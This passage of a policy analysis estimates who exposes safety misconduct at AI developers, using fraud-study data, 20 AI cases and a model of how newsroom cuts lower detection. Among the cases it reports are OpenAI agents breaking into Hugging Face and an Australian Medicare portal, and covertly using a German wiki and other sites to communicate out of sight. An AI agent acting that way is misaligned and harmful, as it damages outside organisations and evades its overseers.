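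The method may also stop working. OpenAI told Forlini that it has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing. If the block works, fewer websites will be attacked, which matters more than the loss of evidence, but researchers will lose the kind of public traces that led them to the wiki and the government sites. Transluce is also now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it will see far more than before, though on terms agreed with the company.

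Watchdog groups use the simpler method of comparing what a company promised with what it published. In the clearest example from 2026, the Midas Project noticed missing risk tiers at OpenAI. Two examples from 2025 show how the method works when the promise is voluntary.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. Outsiders could see this without inside information, and xAI could not plausibly dispute the dates.

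Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published the accompanying safety document only some weeks later. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google had described the early release as "experimental", so the dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Such definitions may matter a great deal because companies usually write their own.

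The comparison is weaker when the promise is vaguer. Koch points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that humans cannot monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself says is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The contrast is awkward, but Pachocki had expressed a wish rather than a commitment, and he could have been sincere and still lost the argument inside the company.

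A watchdog that works from public documents can find a missing document, a missed deadline or a contradiction, but not a false test result in a report that looks complete.

### What a stock market listing adds

In the class-action study, short sellers, analysts, shareholders and law firms exposed 53 of the 152 frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, or 35%. The study credited short sellers whenever bets against a company had jumped. Without that rule, the four groups would have 39 of 142 cases, or about 27%, which is still well above the employees' share.

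Investors have played little visible part in exposing misconduct at AI developers. Meta and Google's parent company have been publicly traded for years, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI safety problem has to be very large to move their share prices. Anthropic did not go public until November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq. OpenAI appears still to be privately held. In early December, *Fortune* wrote that its revenue growth was "reportedly" stagnating, which suggests that the company does not file public accounts.

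A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts, describe its main risks and report significant lawsuits. It must also announce certain major events within four business days, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports. Even before Anthropic's shares began trading, a securities filing of 2 November revealed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026).

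None of this requires a company to report a skipped safety test. Its duty to tell investors about a fact depends largely on whether the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. One skipped test would probably not be material at a company of Anthropic's size, but a danger that could force a product off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June, probably would be.

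SEC rules adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it decides the incident is material. But the rules concern threats to the company's own systems and data. If Anthropic's agents broke into a hospital's network without damaging Anthropic's own systems, the rules might not apply, even if the hospital was badly harmed. OpenAI's agents compromised its own research systems before reaching Hugging Face, so a listed company in the same position would at least have had to consider whether the rules applied.

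A company takes on more legal risk by making a false statement than by staying silent. If Anthropic's prospectus said that the company follows its safety framework, and this was materially untrue, people who bought shares in the offering could sue the company without having to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The company would face much less risk if it made the same statement on a blog.

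A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders who think the directors have failed to do so can sue them, but in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company as valuable as Anthropic, this expands the possible plaintiffs from a few giant investors to thousands of funds and many employees. Such a suit might still be hard to win, because courts usually give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance.

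Short sellers now have a reason to look for trouble at Anthropic, but it is less certain that they can find safety-relevant misconduct. A company that invents sales has to put the false number in its accounts, where an analyst can compare it with cash, inventory and customers' figures. If a company claims to have run a safety test that never took place, an analyst has no comparable records to check. A short seller who suspected this would need an employee to talk, much as a reporter would, and could offer that employee less protection than a regulator could.

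Shareholders' lawyers usually get involved after someone else has revealed the bad news. Since 1995, federal law has also paused the exchange of evidence in securities suits while a judge considers whether to dismiss them, so the lawyers have to start without the company's internal documents.

### What companies must hand over in court

Once a suit gets past that stage, it moves to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery has already revealed information about AI developers that they had not chosen to publish.

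In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. He said he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman before they fired him. The transcript became public months before the *New Yorker* reported on his memos. In a copyright suit against Meta, filings that became public in January 2025 showed employees discussing whether to train models on a library of pirated books. One message recorded approval after the question was escalated to "MZ". The judge had rejected Meta's attempt to keep much of this material secret because he thought the company mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity.

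Neither plaintiff sued over a model's safety. Discovery covers material relevant to the claims, so what it reveals about safety can depend on the subject of the dispute. Companies can also ask the court to keep documents confidential, and most civil cases settle before trial. A developer with damaging test records has a strong reason to settle before they are made public at trial.

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is different because it directly concerns OpenAI's safety practices. If the suit continues, the state can ask for the test logs, the internal policies and any warnings employees gave their managers.

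## Estimating each actor's share for AI developers

At a privately held AI developer, employees probably start about a third of the exposures that the company does not start itself. No one seems to have published such a count for AI developers, so this figure and those below are only illustrative. They combine the old fraud data with 20 recent AI cases, and readers who would code a case differently can redo the arithmetic.

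### The fraud figures without investors

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, short sellers, analysts, shareholders and law firms exposed 53 of the 152 frauds that companies did not reveal themselves. These groups mostly watch share prices, which unlisted developers do not have. Removing their cases leaves 99 frauds.

| First revealer | Cases | Equal-weighted share | Value-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
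| Employees | 26 | 26% | 26% |
| Media | 20 | 20% | 36% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20% | 14% |
| Auditors | 16 | 16% | 12% |
| SEC | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 7% | 3% |

This step assumes that without investors the 53 frauds would have stayed hidden, or that the other groups would have exposed them in the same proportions as they exposed the rest. Nobody can check that, but the study allows two partial tests. The economists had reassigned 17 cases to short sellers because of unusual trading, which could not happen at an unlisted company. Under their original coding, 103 cases remain, and employees lead narrowly with 25%, followed by the media with 21%. Among only the cases in which the economists were most confident, employees again lead narrowly with 28%, followed by industry regulators with 22% and the media and auditors with 17% each.

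Employees' lead also depends on how we group the other actors. Industry regulators and the SEC together account for 30%, more than employees do. The calculation below combines them because the officials who deal with AI developers, such as state attorneys general and the European AI Office, don't divide neatly into the two types. The SEC's part of that 30% is probably too high for a company that doesn't file public accounts.

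Auditors in the fraud study correspond loosely to independent evaluators, and clients and competitors to the organisations and people an AI system harms. The study has no separate category for outside researchers and watchdog groups, and it counted academic publications as media. These groups have exposed enough AI cases to need their own row here, with their share in the fraud data set at zero.

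### Which AI cases count

A case is on the list if it meets four conditions:

- It concerns the conduct of a frontier AI company.
- It became public between January 2024 and 5 December 2026.
- There is a specific reason to suspect safety-relevant misconduct.
- The public had not known about it, even if the evidence was available in public documents.

The third condition does not require proof. Events that belong together count as one case unless they involve separate acts of possible misconduct.

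The 20 cases come from whistleblower collections, watchdog groups, outside researchers, court filings, government statements, news reports and the companies' own disclosures, because using whistleblower collections alone would favour employees. Another search would surely find more cases.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* supplied many candidates. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases and judged 16 relevant to AI safety, with stories in outlets such as the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider*, *WIRED* and the *Washington Post*. Only six of the 16 meet the conditions here. Most of the others concern contracts, departures or business plans. One is about US officials reportedly using Grok to monitor federal workers, which is the government's conduct rather than xAI's. Another is about Meta's benchmark scores, which may have misled people about a model's abilities but not its dangers. Shane Jones's complaint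 about Microsoft's image generator is also excluded because Microsoft is not among the frontier developers considered here.

Compiling such a list automatically would be risky. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, dates the start of the wiki episode to May 2023, three years too early. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 July, but Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and the documents tabled in parliament date it to June. Neither error affects who revealed the case, but similar errors easily could.

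### The 20 cases

In the table, a question mark means the first revealer could reasonably be coded differently. A dagger means the case may not be misconduct.

| Case | Year | First revealer | Originating source | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 2024 | Employees | Former employee | Vox |
| Altman's alleged false statements about safety approvals | 2025 | Employees? | Executives and other insiders | *Wall Street Journal* |
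| OpenAI's shortened safety tests† | 2025 | Employees? | People involved in testing | *Financial Times* |
| Sexual role-play by Meta's chatbots with teenagers | 2025 | Media? | Reporters' own tests | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Google's late safety document | 2025 | Media? | Public record | Technology press |
| xAI's missed deadline for a safety framework | 2025 | Watchdog group | Public record | The Midas Project |
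| Meta's chatbot rules on children | 2025 | Employees? | Meta insider | Reuters |
| Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman† | 2025 | Harmed people | Victim's family | Reuters |
| Child abuse material produced by Grok and not reported | 2025 | Employees | Annotation workers | *Business Insider* |
| OpenAI's withheld research on job losses† | 2025 | Employees | Four insiders | *WIRED* |
| xAI's ignored staff warnings about sexual images | 2026 | Employees? | Former employees | *Washington Post* |
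| OpenAI's poorly controlled tests (Hugging Face break-in) | 2026 | Harmed organisation | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Staff warnings that OpenAI did not mention to Congress† | 2026 | Employees? | Two employees | *New York Times* |
| OpenAI's silence about the German wiki | 2026 | Outside researchers? | OpenAI staff | Reuters |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | 2026 | Watchdog group | Public record | The Midas Project |
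| OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach | 2026 | Company? | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister |
| Attempted hacking of government websites† | 2026 | Outside researchers? | Public web records | Transluce |
| OpenAI's late publication of other agent incidents† | 2026 | Company | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's breach of its own training rule | 2026 | Company | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's undisclosed losses of control | 2026 | Regulator? | OpenAI | California's attorney general |

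Eleven of the 20 codings have a question mark. The wiki case shows why it can be hard to choose which actor to credit. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter write that outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. OpenAI's staff already knew about it, so they were the originating source, but the researchers' work seems to have started the exposure. If an insider took the story to Reuters before the researchers did, employees should get the credit.

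Credit is uncertain in other cases for different reasons. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing described the shortened schedule, and some of them may have worked for outside testing groups. The *Wall Street Journal* could test Meta's chatbots itself, but someone inside Meta may have suggested the tests. Reporters seem to have noticed Google's missing document before the British lawmakers complained, but lawmakers or campaigners could have noticed it first. Users could see Grok's sexual images before former staff described the warnings.

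The Hugging Face coding is firmer, because the company announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. The exit agreements are also a fairly clear case of exposure by employees. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate the agreements, so we would credit employees whether we followed the newspaper story or the complaint.

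OpenAI itself started the exposure in three of the 20 cases (15%), compared with 30% for companies in the fraud study. The calculation excludes these three cases, as the fraud study's did. Of the remaining 17, employees revealed eight, outside researchers and watchdog groups four, the media two, harmed people and organisations two, officials one, and independent evaluators none.

Evaluators had few chances to expose more misconduct. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research for the Hugging Face investigation, and it set the terms. Nolan reports that they had a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only about one week of events. They were therefore very unlikely to find the wiki activity of May and June. METR corroborated the *Financial Times* report on shortened testing, according to AIWI, but did not start the exposure.

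### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Seventeen cases are too few to use alone, and 99 old frauds are too different from AI cases to rely on without adjustment. A simple formula combines the two:

share = (w × share in the fraud data + AI cases revealed) ÷ (w + total AI cases)

The weight, w, is the number of AI cases that we think the fraud data are worth. If w is 20, the fraud data count for slightly more than the 17 AI cases. Employees have a share of 0.263 in the fraud data and revealed eight AI cases, so their combined share is:

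(20 × 0.263 + 8) ÷ (20 + 17) ≈ 36%

There is no correct value for w. The more someone thinks AI companies are a special case, where people expose broken safety promises differently from false accounts, the lower the value they should choose.

| First revealer | Fraud data only | w = 50 | w = 20 | w = 10 | AI cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26% | 32% | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| Regulators and other officials | 30% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
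| Media | 20% | 18% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| Outside researchers and watchdogs | 0% | 6% | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Harmed people and organisations | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Independent evaluators | 16% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 0% |

Employees have the largest share in every column except the first. Officials would overtake them only if the fraud data were given the weight of more than about 170 AI cases, which is hard to justify because the data include only 99 frauds.

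The exact percentages are much less certain. With w at 20, the 95% range for employees is roughly 21 to 52%, which accounts only for chance, not for coding errors or missing cases. Employees' share would fall to 22%, just below the media's 24%, if every doubtful coding went against them, and would rise to 41% if every doubtful coding that could reasonably go in their favour did.

The next table compares the two main candidates under other ways of counting. Each cell gives the results for w = 10, 20 and 50.

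| What we count | Employees | Media |
|---|---|---|
| First revealer | 39%, 36%, 32% | 15%, 16%, 18% |
| First revealer, using the value-weighted fraud data | 39%, 36%, 31% | 21%, 25%, 30% |
| Originating source | 45%, 40%, 34% | 15%, 17%, 18% |
| Carrier | 10%, 14%, 20% | 52%, 43%, 33% |

The count by originating source credits each public-record case to whoever assembled the evidence. It excludes the undisclosed losses of control, because OpenAI itself held the information, and reassigns the wiki case to employees. With these changes, employees are the source in nine of 16 cases.

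The carrier row understates the role of the press because the data from Dyck and colleagues, which count revealers rather than carriers, lower the media's share. The plain count is more informative. News outlets carried 12 of the 17 cases (71%), including all eight employee cases.

In the second row, only the fraud data is weighted by value, because there are too few fines and settlements to weight the AI cases the same way. The media would move ahead of employees in that row if w were above about 58. Anyone who cares mainly about the largest scandals and trusts the fraud data that much should therefore expect the media to reveal more of them than employees do.

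### Does the employees' lead hold up?

Each row below changes one thing about the AI cases and repeats the first-revealer calculation with w at 20.

| Change | Employees | Officials | Media | Outside researchers and watchdogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| Leave out cases that may not be misconduct | 32% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Treat OpenAI's 2026 agent cases as one | 37% | 18% | 18% | 6% |
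| Leave out OpenAI | 31% | 22% | 22% | 4% |
| Leave out every case AIWI collected | 21% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| Count every case AIWI did not collect twice | 30% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Credit the press with unnamed insiders' stories | 20% | 19% | 33% | 11% |
| Count ten more agent websites separately | 28% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Add seven cases revealed by officials | 30% | 32% | 14% | 9% |

Famous cases could be overrepresented in a list this short. Five of the 17 cases concern the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026, and many more people were looking for such behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in. Counting the five as a single case, revealed by Hugging Face, slightly raises the employees' share and lowers the shares of outside researchers and officials, whose cases came largely from that series of events.

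The list also covers few companies. OpenAI accounts for 13 of the 20 cases, Meta and xAI for three each, and Google for one. Without OpenAI, employees still have the largest share, but only seven cases remain, so the result depends mostly on the fraud data. Anthropic has no cases, which may reflect better conduct, more loyal staff or less attention from reporters. The nearest to one was METR's finding about how Anthropic described the speed of its research. If that counted as misconduct, the evaluators' share would rise from 9% to 11%.

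A more serious problem is that AIWI collected seven of the eight employee cases. Without AIWI's cases, employees would fall behind officials. Excluding those cases would go too far, because they are real and most had appeared in major newspapers. A fairer worry is that nobody has searched as hard for cases that began with a researcher, a victim or a regulator. Even if such a search doubled the number of cases that AIWI did not collect, employees would still account for 30%, against 17% for each of the next three groups.

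Anonymous tips matter even more, because six of the eight employee cases rest on insiders whose names the public does not know. Crediting those stories to the newspapers would put the media first, with 33%. Under the fraud study's rule, the press would not get credit for all six, but it might well get credit for exposing Meta's chatbot rules, which Reuters described only as a document it had seen. We should therefore be suspicious of any claim that the press exposes more than employees, or the reverse, unless we know how anonymous sources were counted.

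The choice of what counts as one case can also change which actor has the largest share. A few days after the wiki story, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than ten further websites. These seem to be part of the same undisclosed activity, so they are not counted as separate cases here. If ten of them were counted separately, outside researchers would narrowly overtake employees.

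Those websites also give some idea of how much the list could be missing. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Much of this was unconfirmed, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Still, anybody with a browser could find these cases, and misconduct that leaves no trace outside the company is presumably harder to discover.

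At most one in three corporate frauds comes to light. If AI misconduct is exposed at about the same rate, the 20 known cases imply at least 40 hidden ones. The actors who exposed the known cases might not expose the hidden ones in the same proportions. Many of the hidden cases probably involve skipped tests or altered results that only staff could know about. Employees might reveal most of the cases that come out next, or they might keep quiet and the misconduct would stay hidden.

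The low figure for officials is one of the least reliable in the estimate, because regulators have had the least time to build up a record and may know of violations they have not made public. Officials have revealed only one case so far, but seven more would put them ahead of employees if nobody else revealed any, and seven is not many for several agencies over a few years.

News outlets' role as carriers is the part of the ranking that holds up best, since they carried at least half of the cases in every version of the list above. Employees are the most likely first revealers at an unlisted developer, but their lead depends on crediting them with anonymous stories and on including AIWI's cases. The order of officials, the media and outside researchers changes too easily to base a policy on. Evaluators rank near the bottom unless the auditors' record is weighted heavily, and most of their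 new access is only weeks old.

### What changes when a developer is listed

For a listed developer, the 53 cases that investors and their lawyers exposed are added back to the fraud data, which lowers the employees' share of those cases from 26% to 17%. With w at 20 and the same AI cases, the estimated shares are 31% for employees, 19% for investors and their lawyers, and about 13% each for officials and the media. If w were above 45, investors as a group would have a larger share than employees, although no single type of investor would come close.

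The AI cases offer almost no evidence about investors. Four of the 17 concern Meta and Google, whose shares were already publicly traded, and investors revealed none of the four. That could easily be chance, because even if investors normally revealed 35% of such cases, as in the fraud data, they would reveal none out of four nearly one time in five. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks.

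The 19% is probably too high for misconduct that leaves no trace in a company's accounts, such as a false test result.

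## How weaker investigative journalism would change detection

Companies break more rules after a nearby newspaper closes, according to studies that compare places that lost a newspaper with places that did not. Weaker reporting on AI developers could therefore lead to more misconduct as well as less exposure of it. The size of either effect is uncertain because these studies are about local newspapers, while the outlets that investigate AI developers are mostly national or specialist.

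### Violations after a newspaper closes

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) covers 10,647 factories, shops, warehouses and other facilities of 1,383 listed US companies. Federal agencies penalised these facilities for 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017. More than half concerned workplace safety, and the rest ranged from pollution to fraud against the government. During those years, 33 daily newspapers closed, affecting 1,357 of the facilities.

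The economists compared each affected facility's record in the three years before and after a newspaper closure. They subtracted the change at facilities in the same state that had not lost a newspaper, which removes the effect of anything statewide, such as a stricter regulator. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

The true increase in violations is probably nearer 10% than 1.1%. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, so the economists measured the logarithm of one plus the number of violations. A facility that goes from none to one moves by 0.69 on that scale, so a rise of 0.011 corresponds to about 1.6 extra violations a year per 100 facilities, compared with an average of 16.

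The penalty figure is consistent with the same change. Going from no penalty to the median one, about $15,000, adds 9.6 on the penalty scale. If 1.6 of every 100 facilities made that move, the result would be an increase of about 15%. By this rough calculation, the two headline figures may describe a single effect. If so, the larger one is weak evidence for the economists' suggestion that violations also became more serious.

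Newspapers don't close at random. A declining town might lose its newspaper and see its factories cut corners for the same economic reason. Several tests count against this explanation:

- Before the closures, affected facilities had followed the same trend as the others.
- The rise was concentrated in places with few other newspapers.
- It held when the economists compared facilities of the same company in the same year.
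- It vanished when they assigned the closures to random years.
- It also appeared in closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' classified advertising.

The number of workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after a closure, which suggests that regulators had not started looking harder. The economists also found that toxic emissions, which factories report themselves, rose 18.3% among the facilities with data. Higher emissions are not always illegal, but the figures don't depend on an inspector catching anyone. Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness*, found a smaller rise of 10% relative to the same company's plants elsewhere. The plants emitted more per unit produced, so higher production doesn't explain the increase.

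The effect was weaker when Heese and his colleagues also counted newspapers that had merged, become weeklies or moved online. Many newsrooms today are shrinking rather than closing, which probably has a smaller effect than a closure.

### Corruption and financial advisers

*No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2023) applied a similar method to federal corruption cases and the closure of 65 major daily newspapers between 1996 and 2018. In the published version, charges rose by 6.9%, defendants by 6.8% and cases by 7.4% after a closure, according to Greenwood's 2025 CJR article, *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers*. Drug charges, which a newspaper would hardly affect, did not change. Data from Brazil showed a similar but less clear pattern.

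Corruption charges had already risen noticeably two years after a newspaper closed, but in a small sample of cases, charges came an average of about nine years after the first illegal act. Much of the early rise may therefore involve corruption that began while the newspaper still existed. Officials who were already corrupt might have become bolder, or prosecutors might have handled cases differently.

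Greenwood concedes that the study does not show exactly why corruption cases increased. He writes that prosecutors offered more plea deals after a closure. A summary from George Mason University, where he works, reports the opposite, that more cases went to trial.

A newer study, *When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025), covers far more closures, following nearly 950,000 financial advisers through 247 of them. In an average year, 0.72% of advisers had a recorded case of misconduct, and a closure raised this by 0.14 percentage points, or about 19%. Another version of the method roughly halved the estimate. A comparison with economically similar counties within 75 miles gave about 8%, which is probably the safer figure. After a closure, misconduct also had less effect on whether an adviser left the job, as one would expect if employers had less bad publicity to fear.

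In *When the Watchdog Leaves, the Empire Shrinks*, Cha, Chiou and Wu (2026) found that chief executives made fewer and smaller acquisitions after a newspaper near their headquarters closed, so closures don't increase every kind of bad management. They attribute the decline to investors knowing less about the company, which made financing harder and executives more cautious. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because wasteful acquisitions are rarely illegal, but it suggests that a lack of press coverage can also hurt a company.

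### Why a count of violations can mislead

Apart from the emissions data, all these figures depend on someone catching the offender. Suppose companies in a county commit 300 violations a year and regulators catch 33% of them, or 99. Then the local newspaper closes, violations rise to 330, and the share caught falls to 31%. The official count rises 3%, to about 102, although violations have risen 10%. If the share caught fell to 29% instead, the count would drop to about 96, and misconduct would appear to have fallen.

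Heese and colleagues think their estimates are probably a lower bound because they could not observe undetected violations. But the estimates could be too high if a newspaper had been protecting its advertisers, since its closure might then make misconduct easier to notice.

Li and colleagues tested whether misconduct had increased or investors had become better at detecting it. They compared counties near an office of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, with those farther away. FINRA's investigators rely less on local news than ordinary investors do, so better detection by investors should have mattered less near its offices. Recorded misconduct rose by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that misconduct itself increased.

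These studies mostly measure deterrence. An agency had penalised every violation in the facility data, so the newspaper may have mattered more for embarrassing companies than for finding violations. Heese told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Jonas Heese on the Effects of Local Newspaper Closures on Corporate Misconduct*, that the average worker safety fine is only a couple of thousand dollars, which companies can treat as a cost of doing business. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is also small compared with a large AI developer's revenue, so bad publicity may deter these developers more than the fine does.

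A weaker press would also uncover less misconduct on its own and leave insiders with fewer outlets for their evidence. The closure studies don't measure these losses, but a simple model can show how large they might be.

### A model of lost exposure

Let D0 be the detection likelihood before the press is weakened and D the likelihood afterwards:

D = 1 − exp(−H(1 − c(m + r·e))), where H = −ln(1 − D0)

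The other inputs are:

- c, the fraction of press capacity lost
- m, the share of exposures that the press starts itself
- e, the share that employees start
- r, the fraction of employees' exposures that need the press to reach the public

H is the average number of successful attempts, by anyone, to expose each act of misconduct. If D0 is 0.33, as in the Arthur Andersen study of corporate fraud, H is 0.40. Most acts have no successful attempt, and a few have more than one. The press makes a fraction m of the successful attempts itself and accounts for another fraction r·e by publishing employees' evidence, so cutting investigative journalism by a fraction c removes a fraction c(m + r·e) of all successful attempts.

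Suppose employees start half of all exposures, and the press starts 20% and carries 80% of those that employees start. The press is then involved in 60% of attempts (m + r·e = 0.60), so losing 30% of its capacity removes 0.3 × 0.60 = 18% of all attempts. H falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and detection falls from 33% to 28%. This is slightly higher than the 27% found by reducing the detection likelihood directly by 18%, because another actor would have exposed some of the lost cases anyway.

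The table shows what a 33% detection rate would become after cuts of different sizes. The top row uses the media's share in the fraud study and assumes that employees never need the press. The middle row uses the shares estimated earlier for an unlisted AI developer.

| Inputs | 30% cut | 60% cut | No press at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.132, r = 0 | 32% | 31% | 29% |
| m = 0.16, e = 0.36, r = 0.8 | 29% | 25% | 20% |
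| m = 0.20, e = 0.50, r = 0.8 | 28% | 23% | 15% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the starting figure comes from fraud at listed companies, not from AI. An error in that figure would change the proportional loss only slightly. If normal detection were only 15%, a 30% cut with the inputs in the bottom row would reduce it to about 12%, a proportional loss of 17%, compared with 15% when detection starts at 33%.

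The value of r matters much more. If r were zero, detection would fall by only four points even if the press disappeared. News outlets carried all eight employee cases in the list of AI cases, but that doesn't make r equal to 1, because some of those employees might have gone to a regulator or posted online if no reporter had been available. A value of 0.8 is a guess.

The model also treats the actors as independent. A newspaper story often prompts an official investigation or persuades a second employee to speak, so losing the press would weaken other actors too. But a source whose usual reporter has been laid off may call another. I think the first effect is larger, which would make the table too optimistic.

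The model does not include deterrence. If the 30% cut also led to 10% more misconduct, every 100 acts would become 110. With detection at 28%, the number of acts the public learns about would barely change, falling from 33 to 31, while the number that stay hidden would rise from 67 to 79.

### Do the local results apply to AI developers?

A company in a small town may have only one newspaper covering it. At least eight national or international outlets published stories in the list of AI cases, so OpenAI would gain little if any one of them closed. The facility study supports this, since violations rose mainly where few other newspapers remained.

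*When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* (2026) gives more direct evidence that other outlets can substitute for a local newspaper. It examines companies' voluntary social and environmental work after local newspapers declined. According to INFORMS's *Is the Decline of Newspapers Taking the Pressure Off* (2026), companies tended to keep up or increase this work if national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies still followed them, and to cut back if not. But companies want people to see this work, so national coverage might sustain it without revealing anything they are trying to hide.

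Other findings suggest that a company's fame does little to prevent misconduct when local journalism weakens. In the facility study, the rise in violations was concentrated among larger companies and those that local newspapers had covered most. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies became more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after a newspaper closed, especially large companies with good reputations. Exaggerated claims about AI safety are similar, and may be even harder for outsiders to check.

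National newspapers can partly replace a lost local one, but national and specialist outlets already provide most of the scrutiny of AI developers. If those outlets all shrank at once, no larger press could take over. Studies of local newspaper closures still give good reason to expect that weaker reporting would encourage misconduct at AI developers, but their percentages are a poor guide to how much misconduct would increase.

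### Newsroom cuts in 2025 and 2026

Publishers in the UK and US cut about 6,000 journalism jobs in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025, according to *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026). In 2026, the *Washington Post* cut about a third of its staff, the Associated Press cut 60 editorial jobs, and the BBC announced plans to cut up to 2,000 posts. These figures don't show the net loss, because publishers also hire. The *Guardian*, for example, is ending its use of casual staff but creating 55 permanent jobs.

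Some cuts clearly affected reporters who might investigate companies. The *Miami Herald* lost about 30 positions in September, more than a third of its editorial roles, and its deputy investigations editor said she could not remember a day like it. BuzzFeed cut HuffPost's national desk from seven reporters to three (Katz, 2026, *BuzzFeed Layoffs Cut HuffPost National Desk to 3 Reporters*).

Technology titles have shrunk too. Early in the year, Future, the publisher of Techradar and Tom's Guide, proposed cutting 45 editorial jobs at its technology sites and creating 15, according to Press Gazette (2026). In October its site Android Central reportedly lost its whole editorial team. These sites mainly review products, so their decline probably matters little for exposing misconduct at AI developers.

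The *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Vox and *Business Insider* have all exposed misconduct inside frontier AI companies, and all four made layoffs in 2026. News outlets reported 12 of the cases used to estimate each actor's share, and these four reported five of the 12. *Business Insider* is cutting about a quarter of its workforce, according to Editor and Publisher's *Business Insider cuts 25% of staff as it restructures around subscriptions*.

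None of this gives a reliable value for c. Press Gazette's tally does not count investigative or AI reporters separately, and a publisher in trouble may protect its AI coverage because readers want it. The *Post*'s sports, local and foreign desks were among the hardest hit, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs*. But a local editor interviewed for *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* said investigative work is among the first things cut when money is short. An AI reporter who keeps her job may also lose the editor, researcher or data specialist who helped her check difficult stories.

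### Deals with publishers, legal threats and leaks

AI companies both reduce the press's income and contribute to it. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) explains that chatbots and AI search summaries answer people's questions without sending them to news sites. These companies also pay publishers for access to their articles and fund journalism projects. Dozens of lawsuits are under way over AI companies' use of copyrighted articles.

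A publisher that relies on payments from an AI company has a reason to cover it gently. Heese and colleagues cite earlier research showing that local newspapers wrote more favourably about local companies that advertised with them. So far there is little sign of this in AI coverage. The *Financial Times* and the owners of the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED* signed content deals with OpenAI in 2024, and all three titles published damaging stories about the company in 2025. In early 2026 Axios and OpenAI were planning to expand a partnership on local news, and that November Axios published Mills's report on unreleased models. These deals clearly haven't stopped critical coverage altogether, but published stories don't reveal what editors decided not to pursue.

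Owners can have conflicts of interest as well. Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post* and is the largest shareholder in Amazon, a leading operator of data centres. The Pulitzer Center cites reporting that the *Post* published editorials and opinion columns supporting more data centres, often without clearly disclosing Bezos's interest. The paper's news reporters still published former xAI employees' accounts of warnings the company had ignored.

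Legal pressure may be a bigger problem for reporters' sources. In late 2025 NBC News revealed that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it, as Tani (2025) recounts in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. A large broadcaster has lawyers to handle such threats, but a watchdog group with a few employees may have to choose between paying for a defence and doing its research.

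The law gives sources limited protection. California's constitution stops courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't stop a company from searching its own messages to find the source. In April 2025 the US Justice Department withdrew a policy that had sharply restricted its use of subpoenas against reporters in leak investigations. These investigations usually concern government secrets, so the change matters for AI mainly when a leak involves defence work or federal testing of a model.

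### Reporting paid for by donors

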